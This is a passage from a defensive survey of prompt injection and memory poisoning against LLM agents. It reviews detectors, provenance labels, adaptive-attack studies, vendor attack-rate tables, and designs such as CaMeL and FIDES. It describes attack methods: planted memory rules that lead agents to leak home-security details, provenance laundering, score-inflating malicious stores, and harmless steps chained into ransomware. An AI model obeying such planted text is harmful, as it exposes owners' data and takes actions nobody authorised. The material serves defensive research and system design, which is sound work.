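| Detector | All attacks caught | Attacks with recognisable signs caught | Ordinary-looking attacks caught | False alarms on harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
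| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |

PromptArmor did best, but it relies on a large language model and still missed more than half of the ordinary-looking attacks. Training PIGuard on memory attacks raised its detection of them from 18.34% to 46.66%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 0.33% to 5.33%. An adapted version of PromptArmor caught slightly fewer attacks overall than the original.

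Suppose an email states that the firm copies its invoices to an outside accountant. The statement is harmless if true, but a scanner that sees only the email can't check whether it is. Karunanidhi makes the same argument about the false statements in the Aegis test. The system's scanner caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test but refused none of the 360 false memories. Even a better scanner of the same kind would lack the necessary facts, so the firm can check the claim only against something outside the email, such as its address book or a member of staff.

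Pulipaka and colleagues had better results with a scanner that finds and removes payloads before the assistant reads a document. The best version scored above 0.96 out of 1 at locating payloads. But those payloads were written to make the assistant save something, so the score doesn't show that the scanner would find a plain false statement.

Dash and colleagues also propose a filter that separates trusted from untrusted content during compaction, but they haven't tested one. The firm could have the software write the lasting summary from staff members' messages alone and keep a separate, labelled summary of everything else. This would lose some useful details, such as a delivery date that appeared only in a supplier's email.

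### How an entry is labelled

A provenance label records where an entry came from. The software should assign the label based on the channel that delivered the text, because a model could copy a false claim of origin from the text itself. Aegis treats the user's messages and the system's configuration as trusted, and web pages, tool results and other agents' messages as untrusted. A program that writes to memory can lower its own trust level but can't raise it. The label doesn't show whether an entry is true, since any source, trusted or not, may be right or wrong.

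Labels showing where a memory entry came from can get lost when the agent rewrites what it has read. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls this laundering. For example, when an agent saves a note about a web page in its own words, the note looks like the agent's own work. An attacker can also get a trusted tool to repeat a claim, or create several sources that appear to confirm it. Louck therefore argues that the software must record each entry's true origin when saving it and never let later rewriting raise the entry's authority.

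*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) tries to follow an entry through such rewriting. The system signs each entry with its writer's key and links it to the earlier entries that influenced it. Each link has a strength between 0 and 1. If strong links connect a new entry to an outside source, the system also treats the new entry as untrusted.

The difficulty is measuring influence, because a weak enough link breaks the chain. Ouyang and Hou consider a case in which the measured strength starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each rewriting. The fifth link then has a strength of

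0.9 × 0.7⁴ = 0.22

If the system ignores links below 0.3, the fifth entry loses its untrusted label. A lower threshold would keep the label but also mark more harmless entries as untrusted.

A firm can label every memory entry as untrusted if the agent read any stranger's text in the same session, so it needn't measure how much that text influenced the entry. This is crude, since a useful note about a staff member's preferences gets the same label as a stranger's claim. But it doesn't depend on a model's judgment, and the firm can reduce the inconvenience by recording staff preferences in sessions where the agent reads no outside text.

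### When an entry is retrieved

Memory software can use the labels to decide which entries reach the model. Aegis ranks entries by how similar they are to the question and subtracts a penalty from untrusted ones. Other things being equal, an untrusted entry *u* outranks a trusted entry *t* when

*w* × (sim(*u*) − sim(*t*)) > *p*

where sim is the similarity to the question, *w* is the weight given to similarity and *p* is the penalty. The untrusted entry therefore needs a lead in similarity of more than *p*/*w*.

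Karunanidhi found that Aegis's original settings required a lead of only 0.175. The false statements gained 0.32 simply by resembling the expected questions, so the penalty had no detectable effect. Karunanidhi then raised the penalty to 0.245, with a similarity weight of 0.45. This increased the required lead to 0.245/0.45, or about 0.54, which stopped most of the damage. In a memory whose untrusted entries were mostly harmless, accuracy rose from 31.7% to 70.0%.

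The larger penalty also excluded useful information. When the correct answers were in untrusted entries, the software didn't retrieve them for any of the 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4.2%. Much of what the firm's assistant needs to remember, such as delivery dates, comes from outside email. Karunanidhi concludes that no size of penalty would work under the conditions tested, and suggests reserving a limited number of places in the context for untrusted entries, a design that doesn't exist yet.

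The same result is also relevant to quarantine, which keeps an entry out of ordinary retrieval until someone reviews it. Dash and colleagues propose quarantining entries from untrusted sources but, again, do not test the proposal. If the firm quarantined everything that came by email and nobody reviewed the queue, the assistant would be unable to retrieve suppliers' delivery dates. Quarantine makes more sense for entries that could influence an action, such as those containing an address, an account number or a standing rule.

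Defences also have a cost when nobody is attacking. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, ran four of them on ordinary conversations:

| Defence | Extra tokens | What it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A filter for suspicious phrases | 0% | Nothing |
| A check of each message's source | 0% | Nothing |
| A model that screens each incoming message | 1.5% | 0.4% of messages |
| A model that judges each retrieved memory | 3.0% | 2.2% of the memories it judged |

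None of the four caused a detectable loss of accuracy, although the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. The model that judged retrieved memories withheld at least one for 14.9% of questions. A reviewer examined 50 of the withheld memories and found good reason to withhold only two. The model had judged each memory without seeing the question or the conversation the memory came from. The source check caused no loss of accuracy because the conversations had no source labels and the software treated every message as the user's. This result therefore doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost by using such a check on a firm's mail.

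Some agents search several memory stores at once, and an attacker may control one of them. If the software ranks entries by the relevance scores that each store reports, the attacker can report very high ones. In a test by *memorywire* with two honest stores and one malicious store, 80% of the entries returned were the attacker's. The software can instead ignore the scores and give each entry 1/(60 + *r*) points from every store that returns it, where *r* is its rank there, counting from zero. An entry ranked first by both honest stores gets 2/60, while the attacker's entry gets at most 1/60, and in the test none of the attacker's entries were returned. This works only if most of the stores are honest and agree.

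### What an entry may authorise

A stored preference should never by itself permit a payment, an upload or a skipped check. It shows at most that somebody once wanted something. It doesn't prove who that was, whether they still want it or whether they meant it to cover the present case. Chen and colleagues built one case in which an attacker plants a rule that a smart-home agent should share lock and camera details with an after-sales group without asking again. When the homeowner later requested a maintenance summary, the agent followed the rule and sent the details under each of the four memory systems examined.

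The firm can let memory add checks but never remove them. If the assistant remembers that the manager likes invoices as PDFs, it can act on that. If it remembers an accountant's address, the software should check it against the firm's address book and ask the manager if it isn't there. Permission has to come from the current request or from a policy that staff maintain outside the model.

Measurements by Chen and colleagues support a check at this stage. Across 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, agents recalled the attacker's content in 76.1% of cases and adopted it in 53.7%. The harm followed in 50.3%, so little prevented it once an agent had adopted a false rule.

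Ouyang and Hou built such a check into MemLineage. The agent can still read untrusted entries, but the software blocks a sensitive action if the memories behind it trace back to an outside source. In a simulation of three kinds of attack, signatures alone stopped one and the complete system stopped all three. In six banking tests with a deliberately vulnerable set-up, the attack succeeded every time without the defence and never with it. Each memory operation added less than a millisecond. The simulation used payloads fixed in advance, so it didn't test the system against an attacker who adapts to it. Louck objects that under MemLineage, outside information can never support an action, even when it is correct. Louck's own design allows this once the information has been independently confirmed.

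*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a similar check that uses the platform's records and ignores the memory's wording, so an attacker cannot gain permission by making an entry sound official. But no check on actions can stop a false memory from distorting an answer that a person relies on.

ShadowMem, a proposal with a similar name, protects a different kind of memory. It keeps a separate security record while an agent works (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*). Before each action, a small model adds anything suspicious to the record, then allows or blocks the action. For example, it may record that a file is confidential, then that an email recipient is an outsider, and block the email that would send the file to that person.

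In tests where a malicious user led the agent through a series of harmless-looking steps, ShadowMem cut the attack success rate from 100% to 8.3%. The agent still completed 94.4% of legitimate tasks and used about 7,000 extra tokens per task. When the attacker knew the design and targeted both parts of it, the attack success rate was 12.5%. At most 59 tasks remained for this evaluation after training, so a few cases could shift these percentages noticeably. ShadowMem's threat model explicitly excludes memory poisoning. An owner could use it to watch for chains of actions within a task, but has no evidence that it would catch a false preference saved weeks earlier.

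### After a suspected hijack

Suppose a customer tells the firm that a copy of its invoice went to an unknown address. The firm should act in this order:

1. Stop the agent and its scheduled jobs, and disconnect it from other agents. Pause its machine without deleting it, since the only copy of the memory may be there.
2. Copy the memory, skills, instruction files and logs to storage the agent can't reach.
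3. Revoke every credential the agent could have used or read, and confirm that each one has stopped working, since Cline's exposed token stayed active after an attempt to revoke it. If copying will take long, do this first.
4. Find the first bad entry and everything derived from it.
5. Restore a state from before that entry, or remove the bad entries and repair the rest.
6. Test the agent on tasks related to the attack before reconnecting it.

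With good provenance records, the firm can trace the invoice email to the note about the accountant, and the note to the supplier's message. Without them, it can test saved copies of the memory to find the first bad one. Thirty daily copies take at most five rounds, because each round rules out half of the remaining copies. *MemAudit* (2026) describes software that ranks suspect entries by estimating how the agent's behaviour would change without each one and checking which fit oddly with the rest. In its tests, removing the top suspects greatly reduced the attack's success. Because the method starts from harm already noticed, it may miss a payload that hasn't acted yet.

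Deleting the original entry may not be enough, because poison spread to other entries in all five memory systems that Yang and colleagues tested. With the tuned payload, 37% to 63% of the sessions that retrieved poison retrieved at least one of these later entries. The software may also rewrite a harmless entry to include the payload, so a search for poison has to cover entries that changed after the attack as well as new ones.

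Agents are unreliable at cleaning their own memory. Chen and colleagues gave poisoned agents a general repair request that didn't identify the false entry. On average, the agents removed the false content in 86.3% of cases, preserved all the required harmless memories in 62.5%, and did both in only 56.1%. With GPT-5.5 and the memory system A-MEM, agents did both in 93.3% of cases on OpenClaw and 24.0% on HERMES, so the surrounding software made a large difference. A person should approve the deletions and compare the memory before and after.

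Automatic tools can help with that review. The recovery tool in *memorywire* removes entries from untrusted sources and quarantines trusted ones that read like commands. It can preview its changes, and its deletions are reversible by default. But a trusted entry can contain a false statement that doesn't read like a command, so someone still has to check the most important facts.

Restoring an old copy of the memory is simpler, but it loses everything the agent has learned since. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a more selective repair. In its one worked example, an agent had recorded the wrong name for a button on a web page, then saved a statement and a short answer based on it. The repair software deleted all three entries, had the agent look at the page again and saved corrected versions, leaving the harmless memories in place. The agent then gave the right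 answer. Wiping the whole memory led to a wrong answer, because the agent also lost information it needed. The selective repair depends on the original source still being available and correct.

The firm also has to look outside memory for planted files, scheduled jobs, and changes to supplier or customer details. Restoring the agent's memory won't reverse a change the agent made in the accounting system.

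The final test should use invoice tasks, since false memories mostly affect tasks that resemble them. If a surviving entry would affect one such task in five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing it, while fourteen independent runs have about a 4% chance of all missing it (0.8¹⁴ = 0.044). The runs should be done in a sandbox with dummy invoices and no way to send mail outside, in case the payload is still there.

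## Teaching the model to ignore planted instructions, and filtering them out

Access limits, sandboxes and memory controls reduce the harm a model can do once it follows planted instructions. Developers also try to make models follow them less often, by training the model to ignore them, marking text that comes from outside, or running a separate detector. Much of this work happens before an owner installs the agent, so the owner mainly has to judge how much protection the published success rates imply.

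### How each method works

Fu and colleagues summarise instruction-hierarchy training as teaching a model to put privileged instructions ahead of untrusted text. Role labels in the model's input determine which text takes priority. In a typical training example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains a request for the user's address book. The developer rewards the model for writing the summary and ignoring the request in the page. To be useful as an agent, the model also needs examples in which it should use what it reads, such as a test report that shows which file to repair.

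Training of this kind produces a habit that text imitating a more trusted source can still override, as Ye and colleagues found. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites results for GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. Despite the ranking, existing attacks scored 0.68 and 0.75 on two test sets, where 1 means complete success.

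In adversarial training, the developer plants instructions in documents and trains the model to finish the user's task anyway. The model may learn to resist only the kinds of attack it was trained on. A more demanding version generates new attacks during training that target the model's current weaknesses. OpenAI runs an attacker model called GPT-Red against the defending model to make it more robust, as Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*.

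Marking requires no training. The agent's software puts markers in the prompt to separate trusted from untrusted text, and the instructions explain what the markers mean. A well-known version is Spotlighting, which Microsoft uses, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. A related method, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model still follows it. An owner can add either method to an existing agent. But the markers are only more tokens in the prompt, and how much they help depends on the model, as the tests on poisoned memory showed.

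A detector is a separate program that classifies text as safe or unsafe before it reaches the model, or checks the model's output afterwards. Many are small language models trained on harmless text and known attacks. When a detector flags text, the agent's software can block it, remove the suspicious passage or warn somebody.

Some detectors look for the effect of an injection instead of its wording. Data Sentinel gives a model a document and tells it to ignore the document and repeat a secret word. If the model fails to repeat the word, something in the document has probably redirected it. MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent tries to take the same action both times, the instruction for that action probably came from the tool results.

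### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Researchers have often tested defences like these on fixed lists of known attacks, but a real attacker can see that an attempt has failed and change it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted in this way. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

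Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero for the attacker. MetaSecAlign's developers reported 2% on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with planted instructions, and Data Sentinel's reported that it missed almost no attacks. When Nasr and colleagues ran AgentDojo's fixed attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, as few as 1% succeeded. They then used automated methods that repeatedly tried a text, scored the result and revised the text:

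| Defence | Method | Attack success rate under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text in the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised instruction | 96–98% |
| StruQ | Adversarial training | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Adversarial training | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Adversarial training | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% each |
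| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Dummy task with a secret word | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Second run with a different request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of the model, so their figures are weaker evidence about hijacked agents. The tests also differed between defences, and Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these figures.

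Some successful attacks presented the attacker's action as a step that the user's task required, so reminding the model of that task didn't stop them. Successful attacks on the trained models often imitated system-level instructions. The texts that got past detectors tended to resemble ordinary office notes, and a detector strict enough to flag them would also flag a lot of harmless text. Microsoft's classifier had missed the EchoLeak email for a similar reason. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem.

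More than 500 people also competed online to break some of the defences. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected group of scenarios, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them, so a defence that survives an automated test may still fail against a person.

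These attackers had advantages that someone emailing a small firm would lack. They had plenty of computing power, and the automated attacks on detectors received the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues chose these conditions because security researchers conventionally assume that the attacker knows the design. That assumption is reasonable for any detector that an attacker can download and practise on in private, but harsher for one that runs only on a vendor's servers and reveals nothing about why a message failed.

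### Answers and retests since then

Researchers have kept working on these methods since *The Attacker Moves Second*, and several have tested new defences against attackers who adapt. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) first retested existing defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. On average, the best attack on each defence succeeded in 21.7% of cases when the attacks were fixed and 41.8% when they adapted. Adaptive attacks succeeded in up to 50.0% of cases against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, which had done well against the fixed attacks.

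Those rates are lower than the ones Nasr and colleagues found, but the difference doesn't show that the defences have improved, because the models and attackers were different. The paper says the defences fail because they judge the text the agent has read instead of whether its next action fits the user's task, and because the training examples cover too few kinds of attack. Its proposed defence has the model reason about whether the action fits the task.

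*The Model Knows Better* (2026) proposes defending a system in which several medical agents work on a case by checking conclusions against independent evidence. The defence relies on the finding that a model that has followed an injection will usually reject the injected text when asked to judge it against the observations in the case. When another model rewrote the attack after each answer, the attack succeeded in 54–84% of cases without the defence and 27–35% with it. For attacks written in advance with knowledge of the defence, the success rate fell from 19–52% to 3–14%.

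The small firm's assistant would benefit less from such a check, because it often has nothing to compare a stranger's statement with.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive set-ups in more than 20,000 attacks by an attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked each answer before the user received it was the only defence that held, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. With their default safety settings, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaked every secret in the test, the first two within ten rounds.

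This result applies better to protecting a password than to protecting the customer details in an invoice. Software can block any answer that contains a known password, but it can't block all customer details, because some messages need to include them. Checking answers to the user also doesn't stop data from leaving through a tool call.

### A test with a stronger attacker

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most demanding of the recent tests in November 2026. They built 100 scenarios, each with a user's task and an unrelated goal for the attacker. For example, an agent booking a tutoring session might read a tool result containing an instruction to record somebody's blood pressure. An attack counted as successful only if the agent called the tool the attacker wanted with almost exactly the right details.

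The attacker was a group of 16 agents, in eight teams of two, which shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. Each agent could test 20 texts, for a total of 320 attempts per scenario. This table shows the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded when the attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker in the study:

| Model under attack | Within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
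|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% |

Argon resisted far better than the others, so training can evidently make a large difference. The results also depended on the attacker. Attacking agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash defeated a defending copy of the same model in 27% of scenarios within 150 attempts, while those running on Argon defeated it in 66%. A model's published success rate can therefore go out of date as attackers get better models, even if the defending model never changes.

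In one variation, the attackers started with no stored strategies but could save the ones that succeeded. Argon's success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 attempts then rose to 95%.

Kurakin and colleagues deliberately used harmless goals to measure whether a model obeys planted text at all. A model that records a stranger's blood pressure might still refuse to send out a password, so theft could be harder than these rates suggest. They respond that several harmless-looking steps can add up to an attack. For example, listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine administrative tasks, but together they amount to ransomware.

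They also turned off Google's defences outside the Gemini models. In a separate test on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, they left those defences on and attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash using GLM-5.3. The attack succeeded in 6 scenarios within 25 attempts. A publicly available attack tool succeeded in only 2, so an owner who tested the product with that tool alone would have underestimated the risk. Success rates were much lower in this test, but we can't attribute that to the outside defences because the tasks, the attacker and the number of attempts also changed.

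### What the developers report

Developers now publish attack success rates for some of their models. This table gives recent rates and the conditions of each test. Where a condition is marked "Unclear", the owner should check the developer's system card, the document released with the model, before relying on the rate.

| Model and date | Setting | Attempts | Does the attacker adapt? | Safeguards outside the model | Attack success rate |
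|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Test by the security firm Gray Swan | 1 / 15 | Unclear | Unclear | 0.2% / 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 129 browser scenarios | Unclear | Unclear | On | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Coding | 1 | Yes | Off / on | 7.03% / 2.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Agents reading outside content | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 3.77% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, November 2026 | 100 tool-use scenarios | 150 / 320 | Yes | Off | 13% / 34% |

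The Gray Swan figures for Opus 5 appear in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and the browser result in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The coding figures come from VentureBeat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the GPT-5.6 result and also reports that the model failed on only about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks.

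The rates in the last column come from different tests, so ranking by them would be misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, has a rate of 3.77% in OpenAI's own test, but Schneier on Security reports 20.0% within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan test. On the Gray Swan test, Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0%, and Muse Spark, the best model from any company other than Anthropic, had 16.5%. Comparing results from the same test is fairer, though these figures come from Anthropic's own system card.

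The 0% result in the browser test does not rule out a small risk. If the true success rate were 2.3%, an attacker would still fail in all 129 independent scenarios about one time in 20. A new kind of attack could also do better than the ones the test included.

The setting can matter more than the choice of model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, even without outside safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These figures date from February 2026, and newer models may do better. Still, an owner who gives a coding agent control of a browser or desktop can't assume that its coding results apply there.

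Attackers are also more likely to succeed when they can try repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for the older Claude Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attacker in coding tasks, where the attacker's success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate with a hundred would have been 99%. The measured rate was lower, probably because some tasks are hard to attack even with repeated attempts. Still, a single-attempt figure badly understates the risk to an agent with a public email address.

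Some of these models already have successors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, says the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in some cases. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced newer models, which need separate test results.

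### What a detector's alarm means

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the small firm's assistant reads 10,000 documents, 10 of them malicious. The detector catches 90% of the malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 malicious documents | 9 | 1 |
| 9,990 harmless documents | About 100 | About 9,890 |

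The detector flags about 109 documents, of which only 9, or one in 12, are malicious. The proportion could be far lower on the open web, where Khodayari and colleagues found injections in about 8 of every million pages. At that rate, the same detector would flag about 1,400 pages for each one with an injection.

If the software blocks everything it flags, it stops 9 of the 10 attacks without anyone having to notice them. The agent also loses about 100 harmless documents, some of which might be orders or complaints, though that may be acceptable when somebody can retrieve them later. If the software only warns a member of staff, no document is lost, but that person sees 11 false alarms for each real one and may soon start dismissing them. A warning is also useless if the agent acts before anyone reads it.

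The firm could keep flagged documents from reaching the agent and let staff open them in an ordinary mail program. It could also vary the response according to what the agent can do. An agent that can only write summaries might process a flagged document with a warning attached, while one that can send payments should never receive it.

The calculation assumes that the detector still catches 90% of malicious documents when attackers adapt. If an attacker finds a wording that lowers the rate to 10%, the detector will catch one of the 10 malicious documents and still raise about 100 false alarms. The firm would notice no change in its workload, so a steady number of alarms is not evidence that the detector still works. Even at the advertised 90% rate, one malicious document reached the agent in the first calculation.

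### What this layer is good for

Training and filtering are worthwhile because they reduce the number of attacks that succeed. In the earlier example of a hundred malicious emails, cutting the attacker's chance of success per email from 2% to 0.2% lowers the chance of at least one success from 87% to 18%. Nasr and colleagues defeated every detector they tried, but still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

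These defences can also make an attack take more effort. Against Gemini 4 Argon, attackers running on the weaker Gemini models did not succeed in any scenario within 150 attempts. But attackers running on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, succeeded in about 3% of scenarios. An attacker who can make a few hundred attempts on a valuable target may consider that success rate good enough.

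The developers don't claim to have solved prompt injection. Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with an internal attacker that adapts and combines many known techniques, and PYMNTS describes the attacker's 1% success rate as a meaningful risk. Kurakin and colleagues call the problem "quite far from solved" and advise against relying on training alone.

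An owner should therefore choose a resistant model and turn on the vendor's safeguards, but a low published attack success rate isn't a good reason to give the agent more access. If 0.2% of attempts succeed, an agent that reads 1,000 malicious messages would still obey about two of them.

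## Designing the system so that a hijacked model can do little

Even the most resistant models follow some planted instructions, so an owner should plan for that. The model can read and propose actions while ordinary code outside it decides which actions to allow and where data may go. If a supplier's email causes the small firm's assistant to try to send invoices to a stranger, the code blocks the transfer, however convincing the email was.

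Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) prove in *Conflux* that training and filtering can't guarantee this protection. Suppose an agent reads a document that asks for a change to a supplier's bank details. In one case the firm's manager wrote the document, and in the other an attacker wrote the same words. Any fixed rule that depends only on the text and the user's request must give the same answer both times, so it either lets the attacker through or blocks the manager. Only a record of who wrote the document, kept outside the model, can distinguish the two cases.

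Code outside the model can check whether an action is permitted, but not whether the user needs it, so the model still has to choose among permitted actions. Because code that refused every action would stop all attacks but also prevent any work, an owner needs to know both the attack success rate and the share of tasks the agent completes under each design.

Narisetty and colleagues compare the outside code to a reference monitor, a security mechanism from the 1970s that must check every action. An attacker must be unable to alter it, and it should be small enough to verify. A credential broker is a natural place for these checks.

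### Two models, and six patterns

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting the agent's work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. When the quarantined model writes a summary of an email, the software stores it under a name such as "summary 1". The privileged model never reads the summary, but can use that name to have the software display it to the user.

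*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern and five others. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What the agent loses | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | It can't react to what an action returns | Nothing, if it arrives in a result |
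| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | It can't change course when it learns something | Alter what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools examines each document and returns a narrow answer, such as yes or no | Everything the answer format leaves out | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual model | A privileged model handles untrusted text only by name | It can't plan around what the text says | Corrupt a stored value |
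| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which software then runs on the untrusted data | The program has to foresee every case | Corrupt the values the program uses |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's words from the context before the model writes its answer | The answer can't reflect how the user put the question | Influence the step before the deletion |

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. With a fixed plan, the assistant can only read the calendar and send one email to one address. A payload in a calendar entry can't add a second recipient, but it can change the message the boss receives.

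The firm could use the map-reduce pattern to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. A separate model examines each file and returns only a yes or no for whether it is an invoice. At that stage, a malicious file can at most get itself included, which its author could also have achieved by submitting a real invoice. The protection ends if the model that writes the email opens the selected files.

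Context minimisation is a defence against hostile users. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add text meant to extract a large discount. The software turns the request into a database search, then deletes the customer's words before the model writes a reply from the search results.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. Their patterns prevent the agent from performing arbitrary tasks, so an owner who adopts a pattern has to know in advance what the agent is for.

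### CaMeL, on one request

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, fixes a flaw in the dual-model pattern. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the flaw using a request to send Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are both in the meeting notes. CaMeL handles the request like this:

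1. A planning model sees only the request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time. It fetches the notes and records where they came from.
3. A second model, with no tools, reads the notes and returns Bob's address. The interpreter accepts only something in the form of an email address, and records that it came from the notes.
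4. The second model returns the document's name in the same way. The interpreter fetches the document and attaches a label saying who may read it.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the policy. If the address is one the user trusts and the label permits Bob to read the document, the email goes out. If the address is unknown, the interpreter asks the user.

Suppose an attacker edits the notes and replaces Bob's address with their own. In the plain dual-model design, the privileged model never sees the address and no other component checks it, so the attacker receives the document. CaMeL stops at step 5, because the address came from an untrusted source and isn't on the trusted list.

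If the attacker instead changes the document's name to last year's price list, CaMeL sends the old list. The policy allows this because Bob is a trusted recipient and may read the list, so Bob works from the wrong prices. Likewise, a poisoned document can produce a misleading summary without any forbidden action. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL explicitly leaves such harms out of scope.

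An outsider who can see which requests a program makes may also learn something about the private data behind them, just as they may from an agent's choice among fixed addresses. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind against their own system, one of which uses errors that the attacker deliberately causes.

Narisetty and colleagues report that on AgentDojo, an agent using OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of tasks under attack with CaMeL and 84% without it, and that no attack within CaMeL's scope succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the developers of a rival system found that the agent completed 61.9% of tasks without CaMeL and 30.9% with it, though they allowed the planner three attempts at a program instead of the usual ten. CaMeL's own developers had reported about 35%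 with it. The planner's ability probably matters so much because it has to write a working program for data it hasn't seen.

The second model's task is easier, so the model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. If it runs there, the company that hosts the planner never receives the notes or the document.

### Labels on data and rules on tools

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues published in 2025, keeps track of data with two labels. One records whether a value is trustworthy, and the other who may read it. When the agent combines values, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. In a simple version, let *t*(*x*) be 1 if a value *x* is trusted and 0 if not, and let *R*(*x*) be the set of people who may read it. A value *z* made from *x* and *y* then has

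*t*(*z*) = min(*t*(*x*), *t*(*y*)) and *R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*)

Suppose the firm's assistant writes a message using a supplier's email, which is untrusted, and some customer invoices, which only staff may read. The message is therefore untrusted, and only staff may read it. A rule that every recipient must be in *R*(*z*) stops the message from going to the supplier or anyone else outside the firm. A rule that payment details must be trusted stops an account number in the email from reaching the payment tool.

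The labels spread so quickly that after the agent reads one supplier's email, almost everything it produces may count as untrusted, and it can do little more. FIDES therefore lets the planning model receive very narrow answers from untrusted text, such as yes or no or a choice from a fixed list.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe the guarantee as preventing untrusted data from changing protected actions and secrets from flowing directly to people not authorized to see them. An outsider may still be able to infer a secret from what the agent does. The guarantee also depends on correct labels at the start, and Narisetty and colleagues warn that FIDES as deployed trusts any value whose label was forgotten. Their comparison gives no headline figure for FIDES's overhead or its success against attacks, so the usefulness of FIDES is harder to judge than that of CaMeL.

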